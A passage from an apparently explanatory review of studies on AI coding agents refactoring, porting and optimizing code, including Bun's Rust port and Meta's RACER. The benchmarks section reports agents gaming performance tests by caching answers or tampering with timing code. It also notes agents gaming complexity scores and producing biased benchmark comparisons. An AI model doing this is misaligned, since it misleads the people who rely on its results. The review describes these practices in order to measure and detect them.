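Another approach is to have the agent write a very detailed description and correct it before writing any code. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) tried this on AICode, a coding agent Abenhaïm had written in 717,725 lines of TypeScript. Users lost their work in progress if they closed AICode's panel, so the goal was for work to continue in the background and for the panel to catch up when reopened. Much of the program relied on the panel staying open, so the change touched 189 files. Because it added new behaviour, the change was more than a refactoring.

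AICode did the work on itself, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. The process had four main steps:

1. The agent turned a request of about 20 lines into a formal specification.
2. Fresh sessions compared the specification with the existing code 14 times and made about 85 corrections. The list of affected files grew from 110 to 160 as they found connections that the first draft had missed. The final version ran to 55 pages.
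3. Abenhaïm froze the specification, and the agent wrote the code in under two and a half hours.
4. Another 17 sessions compared the code with the specification and made 116 corrections, stopping when two sessions in a row found nothing.

Nobody ran the program until then. It behaved as specified, and no bugs appeared in about thirty further sessions. The change took three days and cost $2,430, and no human reviewed the code.

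A single case can show that a method can work, but not how often it works or which part of it made the difference. Nobody tried the same change without the specification. Abenhaïm's company distributes AICode, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the code is private. The specification was also only part of the description the agent worked from, because AICode runs under standing instructions of about 250,000 characters, including hundreds of rules that Abenhaïm added after earlier failures.

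The stopping rule is weaker evidence than it looks. If the sessions had been running out of mistakes to find, the number of corrections should have fallen gradually towards zero. Instead, the last rounds on the specification produced 11, 7, 9, 8 and 0 corrections, and the last rounds on the code produced 4, 4, 4, 10, 0 and 0. The sessions that found nothing may have checked less thoroughly.

Checking code against a specification also can't reveal whether the specification is right. When a user reopens the panel, AICode has to set it up, replay the text it has already produced and show new text as it arrives. The request left the order open, so the agent chose one and wrote it into the specification. On the Hugging Face page for *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, a reader asked how Abenhaïm knew the agent had chosen correctly. "I don't," Abenhaïm replied, explaining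 that the task was too complicated. Reading the specification carefully might have helped, but Abenhaïm had only skimmed it.

### When the goals conflict

A specification for one change is of little use once the change is finished. *Continuous Autonomous Refactoring* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that agents continually improve a program to match an explicit description of good code, which the team would revise as the project changes.

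The paper, which the researchers presented in September at ICSME, a conference on software maintenance, is a research agenda and contains no experiment. It sorts the unsolved problems into five groups:

- balancing goals that conflict
- defining and measuring quality
- combining evidence that arrives at different speeds, from test results to customer feedback
- choosing models and coordinating several agents
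- deciding how far to trust the agents

Programmers rarely write down much of what they mean by good code, which is a difficulty for several of these groups. Sun and colleagues imagine a company whose analysis tools report thousands of flaws, many of them deliberate. One function is deeply nested because it has to respond within a strict time limit. Two services contain the same checking code because an earlier attempt to share it caused failures. An agent that knew only the general rules would treat both as mistakes and change them.

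One remedy is to list the exceptions and the reasons for them in the project's instruction file, as Vaughan recommends in *Continuous Autonomous Refactoring*, a blog post about the roadmap. A shop that rounds every line of an invoice at its accountant's request, for example, would need an entry with that rule and the reason for it.

Vaughan also gives an example of making "simpler" checkable by asking the agent to bring a file's cognitive complexity below 10. Cognitive complexity is a score that rises with the number of branches in the code and how deeply they are nested. But an agent can lower the score by splitting one function into many small ones that depend on each other, which makes the program as a whole more tangled even though each function is simple. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that language models do this, and that they sometimes make code faster by using more memory.

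Adding more rules doesn't remove such conflicts, because two good goals can require different code. Sun and colleagues suggest converting each measurement into a score and letting developers decide how much each one counts. Suppose version A of a function gets 8 out of 10 for simplicity and 4 for speed, while version B gets 5 and 9. If the two goals count equally, B wins by 7 to 6. If simplicity counts for 70% and speed for 30%, A wins by 6.8 to 6.2.

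A team can often avoid choosing weights by setting a limit on one goal and pursuing the other. "As simple as possible, but still responding within 20 milliseconds" is easier to agree on than a percentage, and a program can check the time limit. Somebody still has to choose that limit. The programmers who maintain the function may want a higher one so that they can keep the code simple, while the team responsible for customers may want a lower one.

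Sun and colleagues do not say how to settle disagreements like this. Bun's port avoided the problem because one person, Sumner, could decide that the new code should follow the old design and that improvements would wait. When several teams share a program, they need to agree on who decides and record the decision where the agent will read it. Otherwise the agent has to choose for them, as it did with AICode's panel.

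## Does the code become easier to read and maintain?

When agents refactor, the code they change usually becomes slightly smaller and simpler. There is less evidence that refactoring by agents makes later changes easier, which is the main reason to refactor. Agents that keep adding features to a program tend to make it messier.

### What the usual measures count

A program is maintainable if people can correct, improve and adapt it without much effort. That can take months to observe, so researchers usually measure features of the code that tend to go with it:

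- size, such as the number of lines in a function or in a class (a group of related functions and data)
- branching complexity, also called cyclomatic complexity, which is one plus the number of places where a function chooses between paths, for example with an `if`
- duplication, the share of lines that repeat other lines
- code smells, which are patterns that often cause trouble later, such as a very long function

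Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, combine size and branching into a score called erosion. It shows how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

**weight = branching complexity × √(lines of code)**

Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a shop's program has a 36-line checkout function with 11 `if` statements, plus two 9-line functions with two `if` statements each. A programmer splits the checkout function into three:

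| Function | Complexity | Lines | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkout function | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| New function for prices | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| New function for delivery | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| New function for payment | 4 | 9 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Each of the two other functions | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Before the split, the total weight is 72 + 9 + 9 = 90, and the checkout function accounts for 72 of it, so erosion is 80%. After the split, no function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is zero.

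The new code has the same 11 decision points and is five lines longer. Someone who wants to change the delivery charges can read 16 lines instead of 36 if the three parts do separate jobs, but has to read all 41 and trace the calls between functions if the parts depend on each other. Erosion is zero in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

These measures also don't account for names. Renaming a variable from `x2` to `discounted_price` changes none of them, though it may help everyone who reads the code later.

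A better test than scoring the code is to have someone change it later and measure how long the change takes and how often it goes wrong. Such tests are slow and expensive, so most of the large studies rely on scores.

### What agents change when they refactor

*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,256 pull requests that AI agents made to 1,613 open-source Java projects. A detection tool found 51,412 refactorings in them, such as renaming a variable or moving part of a function into a new one. Based on their messages, 26.1% of commits explicitly aimed at refactoring.

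That share is probably too high. A commit counted if it contained at least one refactoring and its message matched any of 87 patterns, which included words as common as "add" and "fix". A commit that added a login page and renamed one variable could therefore qualify. A language model later classed 11.4% of these commits as bug fixes.

Horikawa and colleagues then compared the code before and after these commits. The clearest gains came from refactorings that change both a function's body and how other code calls it, such as extracting a new function from a long one. In this group, classes shrank by a median of about 15 lines, and the complexity across their functions fell by a median of about two points. The median change in the number of code smells was zero, because most of the reduction came from a few commits.

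Even the reductions in size are hard to interpret because the researchers measured classes, not whole projects. When an agent moves half of a class into a new one, the original class shrinks, but the project may grow.

*How do Agents Refactor* (Ottenhof, Penner and colleagues, 2026) compared agent pull requests in 86 Java projects with work by human developers in 86 projects that had not changed since January 2021, before coding agents existed. The agents' five most common refactorings all involved annotations, which are labels that tell the compiler or other tools how to treat code. Developers made a wider range of changes and more often altered the code's structure, for example by moving classes or extracting functions.

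But 22 commits by Claude Code account for 46% of the agents' 36,196 refactorings, and over 91% of the changes in those commits involved annotations. Without those commits, adding an annotation to a function falls from 22.5% of the agents' refactorings to about 6%, close to the developers' 4.8%. In the study by Horikawa and colleagues, renaming variables was the most common refactoring, and OpenAI's Codex made 94% of the pull requests. The two studies therefore differ partly because they include different agents and partly because a few huge commits can dominate a count.

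The studies found that agents seldom reduce code smells. Human developers don't do much better. In the comparison by Ottenhof and colleagues, the developers' refactoring commits added an average of 2.4 smells, perhaps because many of those commits also contained other changes. Cursor was the only agent that did significantly worse than the developers, and that result is based on seven commits.

Agents can remove many more code smells when a system directs them to the right places. *RefAgent* (Oueslati, Lamothe and Khomh, 2025) gave a planning agent measurements of each class and had other agents write, compile and test the changes. Smells fell by a median of 52.5% across eight Java projects, but the median pass rate on the projects' tests was only 90%. In CodeTaste, agents also restructured far more code when they had a detailed plan.

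### How repeated changes make code worse

Agents spend much of their work on a program adding features, which can undo the benefits of refactoring. SlopCodeBench measures this effect with 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. At each stage, the agent starts a new session with new requirements and the code from the previous stage. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code, then extends it to JavaScript and C++, and later to three more languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the program at the first stage has to rework much of it at the second.

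Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5%. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agent had written nearly identical branches for seven options instead of one function to handle them all.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects:

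| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 473 open-source projects | 34% | 19% |
| All agents, average | 68% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 with a list of bad habits to avoid | 21% | 21% |

A newer model doesn't always write cleaner code. Code from OpenAI's models became much cleaner from one version to the next, but code from Anthropic's models did not. Newer models have since replaced all of the ones compared here.

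Instructions made a large difference. When given a list of bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5 produced code with less erosion than the average open-source project, but the share of stages at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The list improved the agents' initial code but did not stop its later decline. Of the three models given the list, only GPT-5.4 finished with better code than it started with.

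The comparison with open-source projects is somewhat unfair. Maintainers have spent years on many of those projects, while the agents had no reviewer and, in the basic version, no instruction to keep the code tidy. Programs that people wrote in a similar hurry would be a fairer comparison. None of the prompts set aside a session for refactoring, an obvious thing for a team to try.

### Continuous clean-up at Meta

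Meta runs such clean-ups continuously with a system called RACER. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (2026), by Mockus, Banga and their colleagues at Meta, describes and evaluates the system.

RACER searches the company's code for unused functions, outdated calls, and functions with high branching complexity. It turns each finding into a task for a coding agent and includes written instructions for that type of problem. Engineers have written more than 500 sets of these instructions. When the task is to simplify a function, the agent keeps trying until the complexity score improves or the agent gives up. After automated checks, an engineer accepts the change, edits it, sends it back, or rejects it.

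Of the RACER changes that engineers merged, 35% had no human edits. This figure excludes rejected proposals, so it isn't an acceptance rate.

Meta's tools record how much time engineers spend on each change. Taking an ordinary manual change as 100%, the averages were:

| Kind of change | Engineers' time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary manual change | 100% |
| Manual clean-up | 76% |
| RACER change that an engineer edited | 34% |
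| RACER change merged as it was | 4% |

These savings are worthwhile only if RACER's clean-ups are as useful as people's. Mockus and colleagues tested this on files that either engineers or RACER had refactored during a three-month period. They compared how long engineers took to change those files in the five months before and the two months after, adjusting for factors such as the size of the change and the programming language.

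The time per change fell by about 18% for files people had refactored and about 22% for files RACER had refactored, so RACER's clean-ups seem to have been at least as useful as the engineers'.

The study can't show that refactoring caused the fall, because it has no comparison group of unrefactored files. Engineers may have become faster for other reasons, such as better tools. RACER also chose its own tasks and may have picked files that were easier to improve. The study measured only the time engineers spent, not whether their later changes contained fewer mistakes.

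### When someone else changes the code

RACER makes limited changes to working code, while a rewrite leaves people with much more AI-written code. Two experiments have tested how easy such code is to change.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) studied human programmers, nearly all of them professionals. In the first phase, some developers added a feature to a small Java web application with AI assistants, and others did so without them. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of the finished versions at random and extended it without AI.

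The median time was 136 minutes for the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the rest, but the times varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code. The final code was rated almost the same by CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that Borg's employer, CodeScene, calculates from code smells. The averages were 8.49 for the AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the rest.

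The experiment had only 75 people, so it could reliably detect only a large effect. It also used the assistants of late 2024, which mostly completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat, and a person decided what to keep. The result is reassuring about that way of working, but it doesn't show what happens when an agent writes the code alone.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared how well agents could change human code and code that an agent had rewritten. They used 1,377 benchmark tasks, each of which asks for a change to a real project. For each task, they removed the code inside the functions that the change would affect and had an agent rewrite it, which amounts to a very small rewrite. They kept the new version only if it passed the tests that the original code had passed. An agent then attempted the requested change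 twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's.

In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents did worse when they started from agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring tasks. However, there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and GPT-5 did slightly better on them when it started from agent-written code.

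Size and complexity mostly did not explain the gap. The clearest warning signs were small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors. The rewritten functions had passed the existing tests, but some differed from the originals in ways that mattered for the next change. Part of the gap may also come from the final tests, which the projects' developers wrote with the human code in mind.

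These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Borg and colleagues, whose experiment would probably have missed an effect of this size. Human developers might also notice and work around odd error handling where an agent would not.

### Why studies of real projects disagree

*Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents for Code Refactoring and Maintainability* (Joshi, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared 321,986 pull requests by agents and people in open-source projects across four programming languages. It also tracked the code from three days to two months after developers merged it.

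Agents refactored less often than people, but each refactoring tended to affect more code. Code changed by agents was more likely to contain code smells, though its median size and complexity scores were similar to those of human code. After the first few days, the two kinds of code followed similar trends, except that programmers or agents returned to the agent-modified parts more often.

Those return visits are hard to interpret, because someone may come back to code because it is faulty or because the project is growing and that part is useful. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) separates the two by sorting later changes by purpose. In 182 projects, agent code did not consistently need more maintenance overall, but it did need more corrections, a difference that a study counting all later changes equally could miss.

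Other studies measure survival, meaning how long a line lasts before someone changes it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes their contradictory results. One study found that human-written lines outlast those of every agent it covered, while another found that people change some agents' code less often than human code. The results can depend on how long researchers follow the code and how they identify who changed it. Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality, since a line may last because it is good or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

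*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five AI agents and finds that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, they differ more from each other than from people. An average for "AI code" therefore depends heavily on which agents are in the sample. Studies of small, separate pull requests can also miss the decline that SlopCodeBench found, which builds up over many changes to the same program.

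### Whether tidy code helps agents

If agents will do most of the future work on a program, it matters whether tidy code helps them too. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that medium-sized models broke programs less often when the code they refactored already had a high CodeHealth score. Claude Code, which made more cautious changes, showed no significant difference.

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran a more controlled test. They work at SonarSource, which makes SonarQube and has an interest in showing that clean code matters. They prepared six pairs of programs, each with a tidy and a messy version that behaved the same. They had agents make clean code messier for three pairs and clean up messy code for the other three. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

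The agent was no more successful on the tidy code, passing 91.3% of the tests compared with 92.1% on the messy versions. But it worked more efficiently on the tidy code, using 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returning 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The effect on the agent's token use depended on how the code was cleaned up. In one program, two functions each contained a list of cases several hundred lines long. The clean-up split each function into about ten smaller ones with descriptive names. The agent could then search for the part it needed, and used 35% fewer input tokens on a task in that code. In another program, the clean-up left the central function unchanged and split up the code around it. The agent had more places to look and used 8% more input tokens.

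These results are for single tasks, and the agent's token use often more than doubled between attempts at the same task, so the overall saving of about 7% is more reliable, though small. At that rate, a team that tidied its code only to save tokens would break even only after spending about 14 times the cost of the clean-up on later agent work.

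## Does the rewritten code run faster and fail less often?

Rewritten code usually runs faster, but the published gains range from about 2% to more than sixtyfold, depending on what made the old code slow. There is less evidence about failures. Bun's port fixed 128 old bugs and stopped a large memory leak, though the creator of its old language disputes how much of the overall improvement required a rewrite.

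### Where speed comes from

A programmer or an agent can make a program faster in several ways:

- **A better algorithm**, meaning a method that needs fewer steps. To find duplicates among 10,000 orders, a program can compare every pair, which takes about 50 million comparisons. It can also keep an index of the order numbers it has seen and look each new one up, which takes 10,000 look-ups.
- **Less repeated work**, such as reading a table of tax rates once instead of once per order.
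- **A faster language.** Rust, Zig and C are compiled languages, so the processor runs their instructions directly. Python and JavaScript need another program to interpret or translate the code while it runs.
- **Compiler settings**, which control how hard the compiler tries to produce fast instructions.

Only a faster language requires a port. An agent can make the other improvements in the existing program.

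Speeding up one part of a program also helps only as much as that part matters. Measured as fractions of the old running time:

**new time = part left alone + (part improved ÷ its speed-up)**

If a program spends 10% of its time in one part and an agent makes that part 6 times faster, the program runs in 0.90 + 0.10 ÷ 6, or about 0.917, of its original time, which saves about 8%. Making the same part 21 times faster saves only 9.5%.

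### What a new language adds

In GitHub's own benchmarks, which Jovanović reports, the Copilot runtime was 3 to 6 times faster in Rust than in TypeScript when it ran as a separate process. It was 6 to 21 times faster when embedded in the program that uses it, an option developers still have to turn on. Embedding removes the delay of passing messages between two programs, so the higher figures probably reflect that change as well as the new language.

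A coding agent spends much of its time waiting for an AI model to answer, so users' tasks are unlikely to finish 21 times sooner. If the runtime's work were 10% of the wait, the arithmetic above would apply. Users may still notice the difference when they start the tool or move around in it, and GitHub (2026) described the command-line version as "significantly faster" in its August release notes.

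Bun gained much less because Zig was already a fast compiled language. Sumner measured improvements of about 2 to 5%. A test web server handled 177,700 requests a second instead of 169,600, and one large website took 13.03 seconds to build instead of 13.62. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, started in 464 milliseconds instead of 517 on a typical Linux machine.

Porting code from one compiled language to another may not change its speed. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* describes a port of the software that runs OCaml programs. The developer expected compiled programs to run 10 to 20% slower because the port copied the C code so closely, but found that they ran at about the same speed.

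### Eight scientific programs

Scientists often write software quickly to support one paper, and then a whole field comes to depend on it. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight projects that used AI agents to improve such software. Most of the programs analyse genetic data.

| Project | What changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry | Replaced an ageing machine-learning library | Same predictions, within small tolerances |
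| cyvcf2 | Modernized installation, testing and releases | Updated build and release process |
| rustar-aligner | Rewrote over 20,000 lines of C and C++ in Rust | Over 99.8% agreement with the old program on 10,000 sequences |
| bayesm | Rewrote selected statistical methods from an R package in Rust | Faster on the workloads tested |
| hifiasm | Optimized the slowest parts of a C program | 25.1% less time on synthetic data, 14.7% on real data |
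| HI.SIM | Made small edits to the existing program | 31% less time, with identical output |
| RustQC | Replaced 15 quality-control tools with one Rust program | 14 min 54 s instead of 15 h 34 min |
| HelixForge | Moved the work to a graphics processor and dropped a slow step | 59.6 times faster overall |

The two largest gains came from redesigning the work. RustQC replaced 15 tools that each read through large data files. It reads the data once, which cut disk traffic from 2.5 terabytes to 0.1. The old time of over 15 hours adds together the tools' separate running times, so a laboratory that ran several at once would save less elapsed time than that total suggests.

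HelixForge adds known mutations to real genetic data so that researchers can test whether other programs find them. The old method launched several outside tools for every mutation. The new version's editing stage was 98.6 times faster, but the whole program was only 59.6 times faster. If the rest of the program took as long as before, editing must have taken about 99.3% of the old running time. The remaining 0.7% would account for about 40% of the new running time, so speeding up editing further would help much less.

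HI.SIM's agent worked with essentially no human help after the first prompt. It removed repeated calculations, unnecessary copying and many small writes to disk, and checked that every byte of output stayed the same. Faults like these are common in hastily built code, and fixing them is a good first job for an agent because it can check the new code's output against the old program's.

Li and colleagues relied on results reported by the people who did the projects, and did not reproduce every benchmark. They also collected the cases after the work was finished, so failed projects are probably under-represented. Both lead authors work at OpenAI, which sells coding agents.

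### Thirty-five translated packages

A larger set of ports shows how much the starting language matters. In *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics*, Henriksson attempted about 40 translations with Claude and Codex and brought 35 packages to a usable state. The agents had to translate each old function into one Rust function with the same logic, which left little room for better algorithms.

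Most of the Rust versions matched or beat the originals on speed. The C and C++ packages took by far the most work to match, because their programmers had already optimized them. Rewriting the Java packages produced large gains, but Java is hard to measure fairly. It starts slowly and speeds up as it compiles the code it uses most, so a short test understates its speed.

Memory use was less predictable. Several Rust versions used more memory than the originals, and Henriksson thinks fixing this would mean giving up either the function-by-function match or some of Rust's safety.

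The larger speedups came from how Henriksson used the translated packages. His program, Bascet, analyses genetic data from individual cells, and a modern dataset can contain 100 million of them. If an outside tool took one second to start, starting it separately for each cell would take 1,157 days. After translation, Bascet could call the tools' functions directly and load their databases once. SKESA, one of the heavily optimized programs that had been hard to match in Rust, ran over three times faster inside Bascet.

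These measurements give only a general picture. Claude or Codex, with some guidance, chose a different benchmark for each package. Henriksson switched to Codex for the final measurements because Claude often produced biased comparisons.

### How benchmarks catch a false speed-up

Leaving out some of a program's work is an easy way to make it faster, so benchmarks for AI optimization have to test correctness as well as running time.

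*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 102 cases in which an expert had made an open-source project faster. The agent receives the code from before the expert's change and a script that runs the slow operation, then tries to make that operation faster. An attempt succeeds only if the program passes its correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speed-up.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method but checks each change with the project's own tests and scores the agent's speed-up as a fraction of the expert's. *SWE-Perf* (2025) also draws its tasks from real open-source projects.

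*PerfAgent* (2026) compares GSO with a 100-task sample from SWE-fficiency. GSO's experts typically changed 140 lines of code, compared with 20 in SWE-fficiency, and more than half of the code they changed was in languages other than Python. Unlike SWE-fficiency, GSO also has hidden tests, which make it harder for an agent to tailor its change to the script it can see.

An agent can fake a speedup and still pass correctness tests. For example, it can have a function store its answer on the first run and return the stored copy on later runs. If the benchmark repeats the same input, the program looks much faster and every answer is right, but a user with new input gains nothing. An agent can also tamper with the timing code. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts gamed the task in ways that correctness tests did not catch. GSO now publishes an adjusted score, using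 a detector that compares each change with the expert's solution and the tests.

The benchmarks' first results are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved greatly since. Agents succeeded on fewer than 5% of GSO's tasks in May 2025, and on SWE-fficiency in November 2025 they averaged less than 0.23 times the expert's speed-up. Both teams found that agents had trouble locating the slow part of the program.

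Microsoft's experience also suggests that optimization is harder for agents than clean-up. Over the ten months of agents' work that Microsoft reviewed on .NET, its platform for running programs, its engineers merged 535 of 878 pull requests. According to a summary on daily.dev, clean-up tasks succeeded 84.7% of the time and performance tasks 54.5%. Engineers can often confirm that a clean-up is correct by reading it, but they also have to measure whether a performance change makes the code faster.

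A company can test its own rewrite as the benchmarks do, by timing the program on inputs the agent has never seen, preferably real ones. In the hifiasm project, the saving on real human data was less than 60% of the saving on synthetic data, even though the agent had seen neither.

### Why Bun leaks less memory

Bun's old crashes and leaks came largely from mixing two ways of managing memory. JavaScript has a garbage collector, which automatically releases unused memory. Zig leaves that job to the programmer, so Bun's developers had to track which parts of the program still needed each piece of data. In one bug, a user's program could reset a compression stream while a background task was still writing to it. The task then used memory that Bun had already released, and the program crashed.

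Safe Rust rules out this kind of crash and also makes cleaning up more automatic. In Zig, a programmer can write `defer` followed by a clean-up instruction, but has to do so everywhere the program uses that kind of data, and the program leaks if somebody forgets one place. In Rust, the programmer writes the clean-up once, in a function called `drop`, and the compiler inserts a call to it wherever the data goes out of use, including in error-handling paths, which programmers seldom test.

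Sumner measured the effect by bundling the same 60-file project repeatedly without restarting Bun:

| Builds completed | Memory, old version | Memory, Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,914 MB | 526 MB |
| 1,000 | 3,506 MB | 586 MB |
| 1,500 | 5,097 MB | 608 MB |
| 2,000 | 6,745 MB | 609 MB |

The old version leaked about 3 MB of memory with every build, so a development server that rebuilt a project all day would eventually run out. The Rust version's memory use levelled off, growing by only 1 MB over the last 500 builds.

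Bun 1.4.0, the first version in Rust, also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. They range from crashes and leaks to help text in the wrong colour, so Rust's memory rules can't explain all the fixes. The port also introduced 19 known regressions.

A count of fixed bugs doesn't show how often the program fails for its users, because one bug may crash thousands of servers while another affects nobody. Crashes per million hours of use, before and after the port, would be a better measure. The available evidence from real use is favourable but informal. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, had trouble with leaks and with connections that did not recover after a paused server resumed. These problems were gone when it tried the Rust version. Sumner says "barely anyone noticed" when Claude Code switched to the Rust version. Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code and confirmed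 that it contained Bun 1.4.0.

### The code Rust cannot check

About 4% of Bun's Rust code, or roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines, is inside blocks marked `unsafe`. The marker permits operations that the compiler cannot verify, such as following a raw memory address. Code in these blocks may be correct, but the programmer or agent has to guarantee its safety.

Most of these blocks exist because Bun uses Safari's JavaScript engine and libraries for encryption and databases, all written in C or C++. When Rust code calls one of these libraries, the Rust compiler can't check what the library will do with the memory it receives. Of the unsafe blocks, 78% are a single line, typically a call into a C library or an address that came from C++. The team expects to remove some of the others, which remain because the port copied the Zig code so closely. But Bun will have some unsafe code as long as it uses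 these libraries.

The 4% also understates how much of Bun is outside Rust's guarantees, because it leaves out the outside libraries and Bun's own C++, which was about 20% of Bun's own code before the port. A mistake in an unsafe line can also corrupt data that safe code uses later, so the crash may appear far from its cause. Rust's `unsafe` marker at least makes the risky lines easy to find, whereas Zig had nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

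Porting code to Rust can therefore fail to make it much safer. When Henriksson's agents translated C programs function by function, the result was full of raw addresses and manual memory management, so Rust could not guarantee it was free of memory errors. He needed a separate pass to rewrite it in ordinary Rust. For one 31,000-line image library, the first translation took 10 hours and the rewrite took almost nine more.

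Rust's rules allow memory leaks. Claude and Codex both sometimes added instructions to "forget" a piece of memory, which makes Rust skip its automatic clean-up. The program compiles and gives the right answers, but its memory use grows. Henriksson concluded that someone still has to audit the code for such leaks.

### Timeouts, retries and security

Many failures are unrelated to memory. Suppose a shop's checkout program sends a bank a payment request and receives no reply. Without a timeout, which limits how long the program waits, the customer's page may freeze. If the program times out and retries, the customer may pay twice, because the bank may have approved the first request even though its reply was lost. A safe retry sends the same payment number again so that the bank can recognize the duplicate.

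Compilers don't detect missing timeouts or dangerous retries. A faithful port copies these weaknesses from the old program, and protections that the old program had can be lost if the port is careless. To make the new program more resilient, its description has to specify what should happen when each outside service is slow, unavailable or returns wrong results. Someone also has to test those cases by deliberately making the services fail.

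Error handling involves a similar choice. On Mac and Linux computers, Bun's Zig version did not check whether the program was reading or writing past the end of a list. The Rust version checks for this and stops the program if it does. Stopping is safer than silently overwriting other data, but it looks like a new crash to a user whose program used to keep running.

Moving code into safe Rust improves security by preventing attacks that exploit memory errors, which are common targets. It doesn't fix a missing permission check or stop a password from being written to a log, and agents can introduce flaws of this kind when they rewrite code. Patel and colleagues found small differences in input checking in rewritten functions. These could create security flaws, because input checks are one of a program's main defences.

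Sumner does not say how many flaws Bun's 11 rounds of AI security review found, or how many were already in the Zig version, so the reviews don't show whether the port added or removed flaws overall. To find out, the team would need to run the same review on both versions and sort the problems into old, new and fixed. Repeating that after each later round of AI edits would show whether the edits were making the program safer.

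Henriksson's agents could update a translated package to match a new version of the original in under an hour, which makes it practical to maintain many translations. But if an attacker slipped malicious code into the original, agents that automatically copied every change would spread it, so Henriksson suggests updating more cautiously.

### Did Bun need Rust?

Kelley (2026) argued in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Bun could have had many of these gains without leaving Zig. Kelley created Zig and has a reason to defend it, just as Sumner has a reason to present the port favorably, but several of Kelley's points are easy to check against Sumner's account.

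Sumner credits the speed improvement to link-time optimization, a compiler setting that optimizes a program's separately compiled pieces together. With it, the compiler can copy a small C++ function into the Rust code that calls it, which saves the time the call would take. Kelley replied that Zig had supported link-time optimization for as long as Bun had existed. Zig used to turn it on by default, but stopped because of bugs in LLVM, the compiler software that Zig and Rust share. He added that the same bugs affect Rust.

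Sumner's figures on size partly support Kelley. The Linux version of Bun shrank by 18 MB, from 88 MB to 70 MB, but the port itself removed only 6.8 MB of that. On Windows, the port removed 3.8 MB of an 18 MB reduction. The rest came from later work that the team could also have done in Zig, such as merging identical functions and removing unused language data. Even the port's share was largely due to the old code's heavy use of `comptime`, a Zig feature that runs code during compilation and can generate many copies of a function. Kelley says Zig's developers had warned Bun's team about this for years.

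The memory result is harder to credit to Rust alone or to the team's other work alone. The team first improved its tool for tracking leaks, which did not require Rust. But it had tried to fix the same leak in Zig and never merged the fix, because without automatic clean-up it was hard to be confident the fix was right. Rust's compiler also reuses temporary memory more efficiently than Zig's. As a result, the Rust version successfully read a file nested 25,000 levels deep, failing a test that required Bun to run out of space.

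Kelley thinks teams get rid of bugs mainly by spending engineering time on them. His example is TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig under strict rules. Sumner says the Bun team was fuzzing the Zig version around the clock, but Kelley says the team told him it was not fuzzing at all. Fuzzing finds bugs in any language, so Bun did not need a port to benefit from it.

Two versions of Bun can't settle the argument, because they differ in both language and engineering. Four versions could. For the size of the Linux program, Sumner's figures fill in three of them:

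| | Without the extra size work | With the extra size work |
|---|---|---|
| Zig | 88 MB | Unknown |
| Rust | About 81 MB | 70 MB |

The missing version is Zig with the same improvements. If it came to 70 MB, the rewrite wasn't needed to reduce size. If it came to 77 MB, Rust would account for the last 7 MB of the reduction. For speed, two of the four versions are missing, because Sumner compared only the old Zig version with the finished Rust one. A fair test would run all four versions on the same machine and the same tasks, and would count link-time optimization as one of the improvements.

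Comparing stability would take longer. The team could fuzz the improved Zig version and the Rust version for the same number of hours. It could also randomly assign users to one version or the other and count crashes. Both versions should get the same budget. With the port's $165,000 token budget, agents working on the Zig code might have found many of the same bugs, but they might also have introduced new ones that Rust's compiler would have rejected.

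The comparison should include compile times too, since developers and agents recompile a program constantly. Kelley reports that the Zig compiler, at about 600,000 lines, takes 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds to rebuild after an edit. He asked for the equivalent figures for the Rust version of Bun, which Sumner's post does not give.

FastQC, a tool that checks the quality of genetic data, comes closest to providing the missing version. The RustQC team used agents to rewrite it from Java into Rust, which made it three times faster. They then made the same improvements to the Java program, which also became three times faster. The rewrite helped the team find the improvements, but FastQC's users could have them without switching to a new program.

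## How can behaviour change without anyone noticing?

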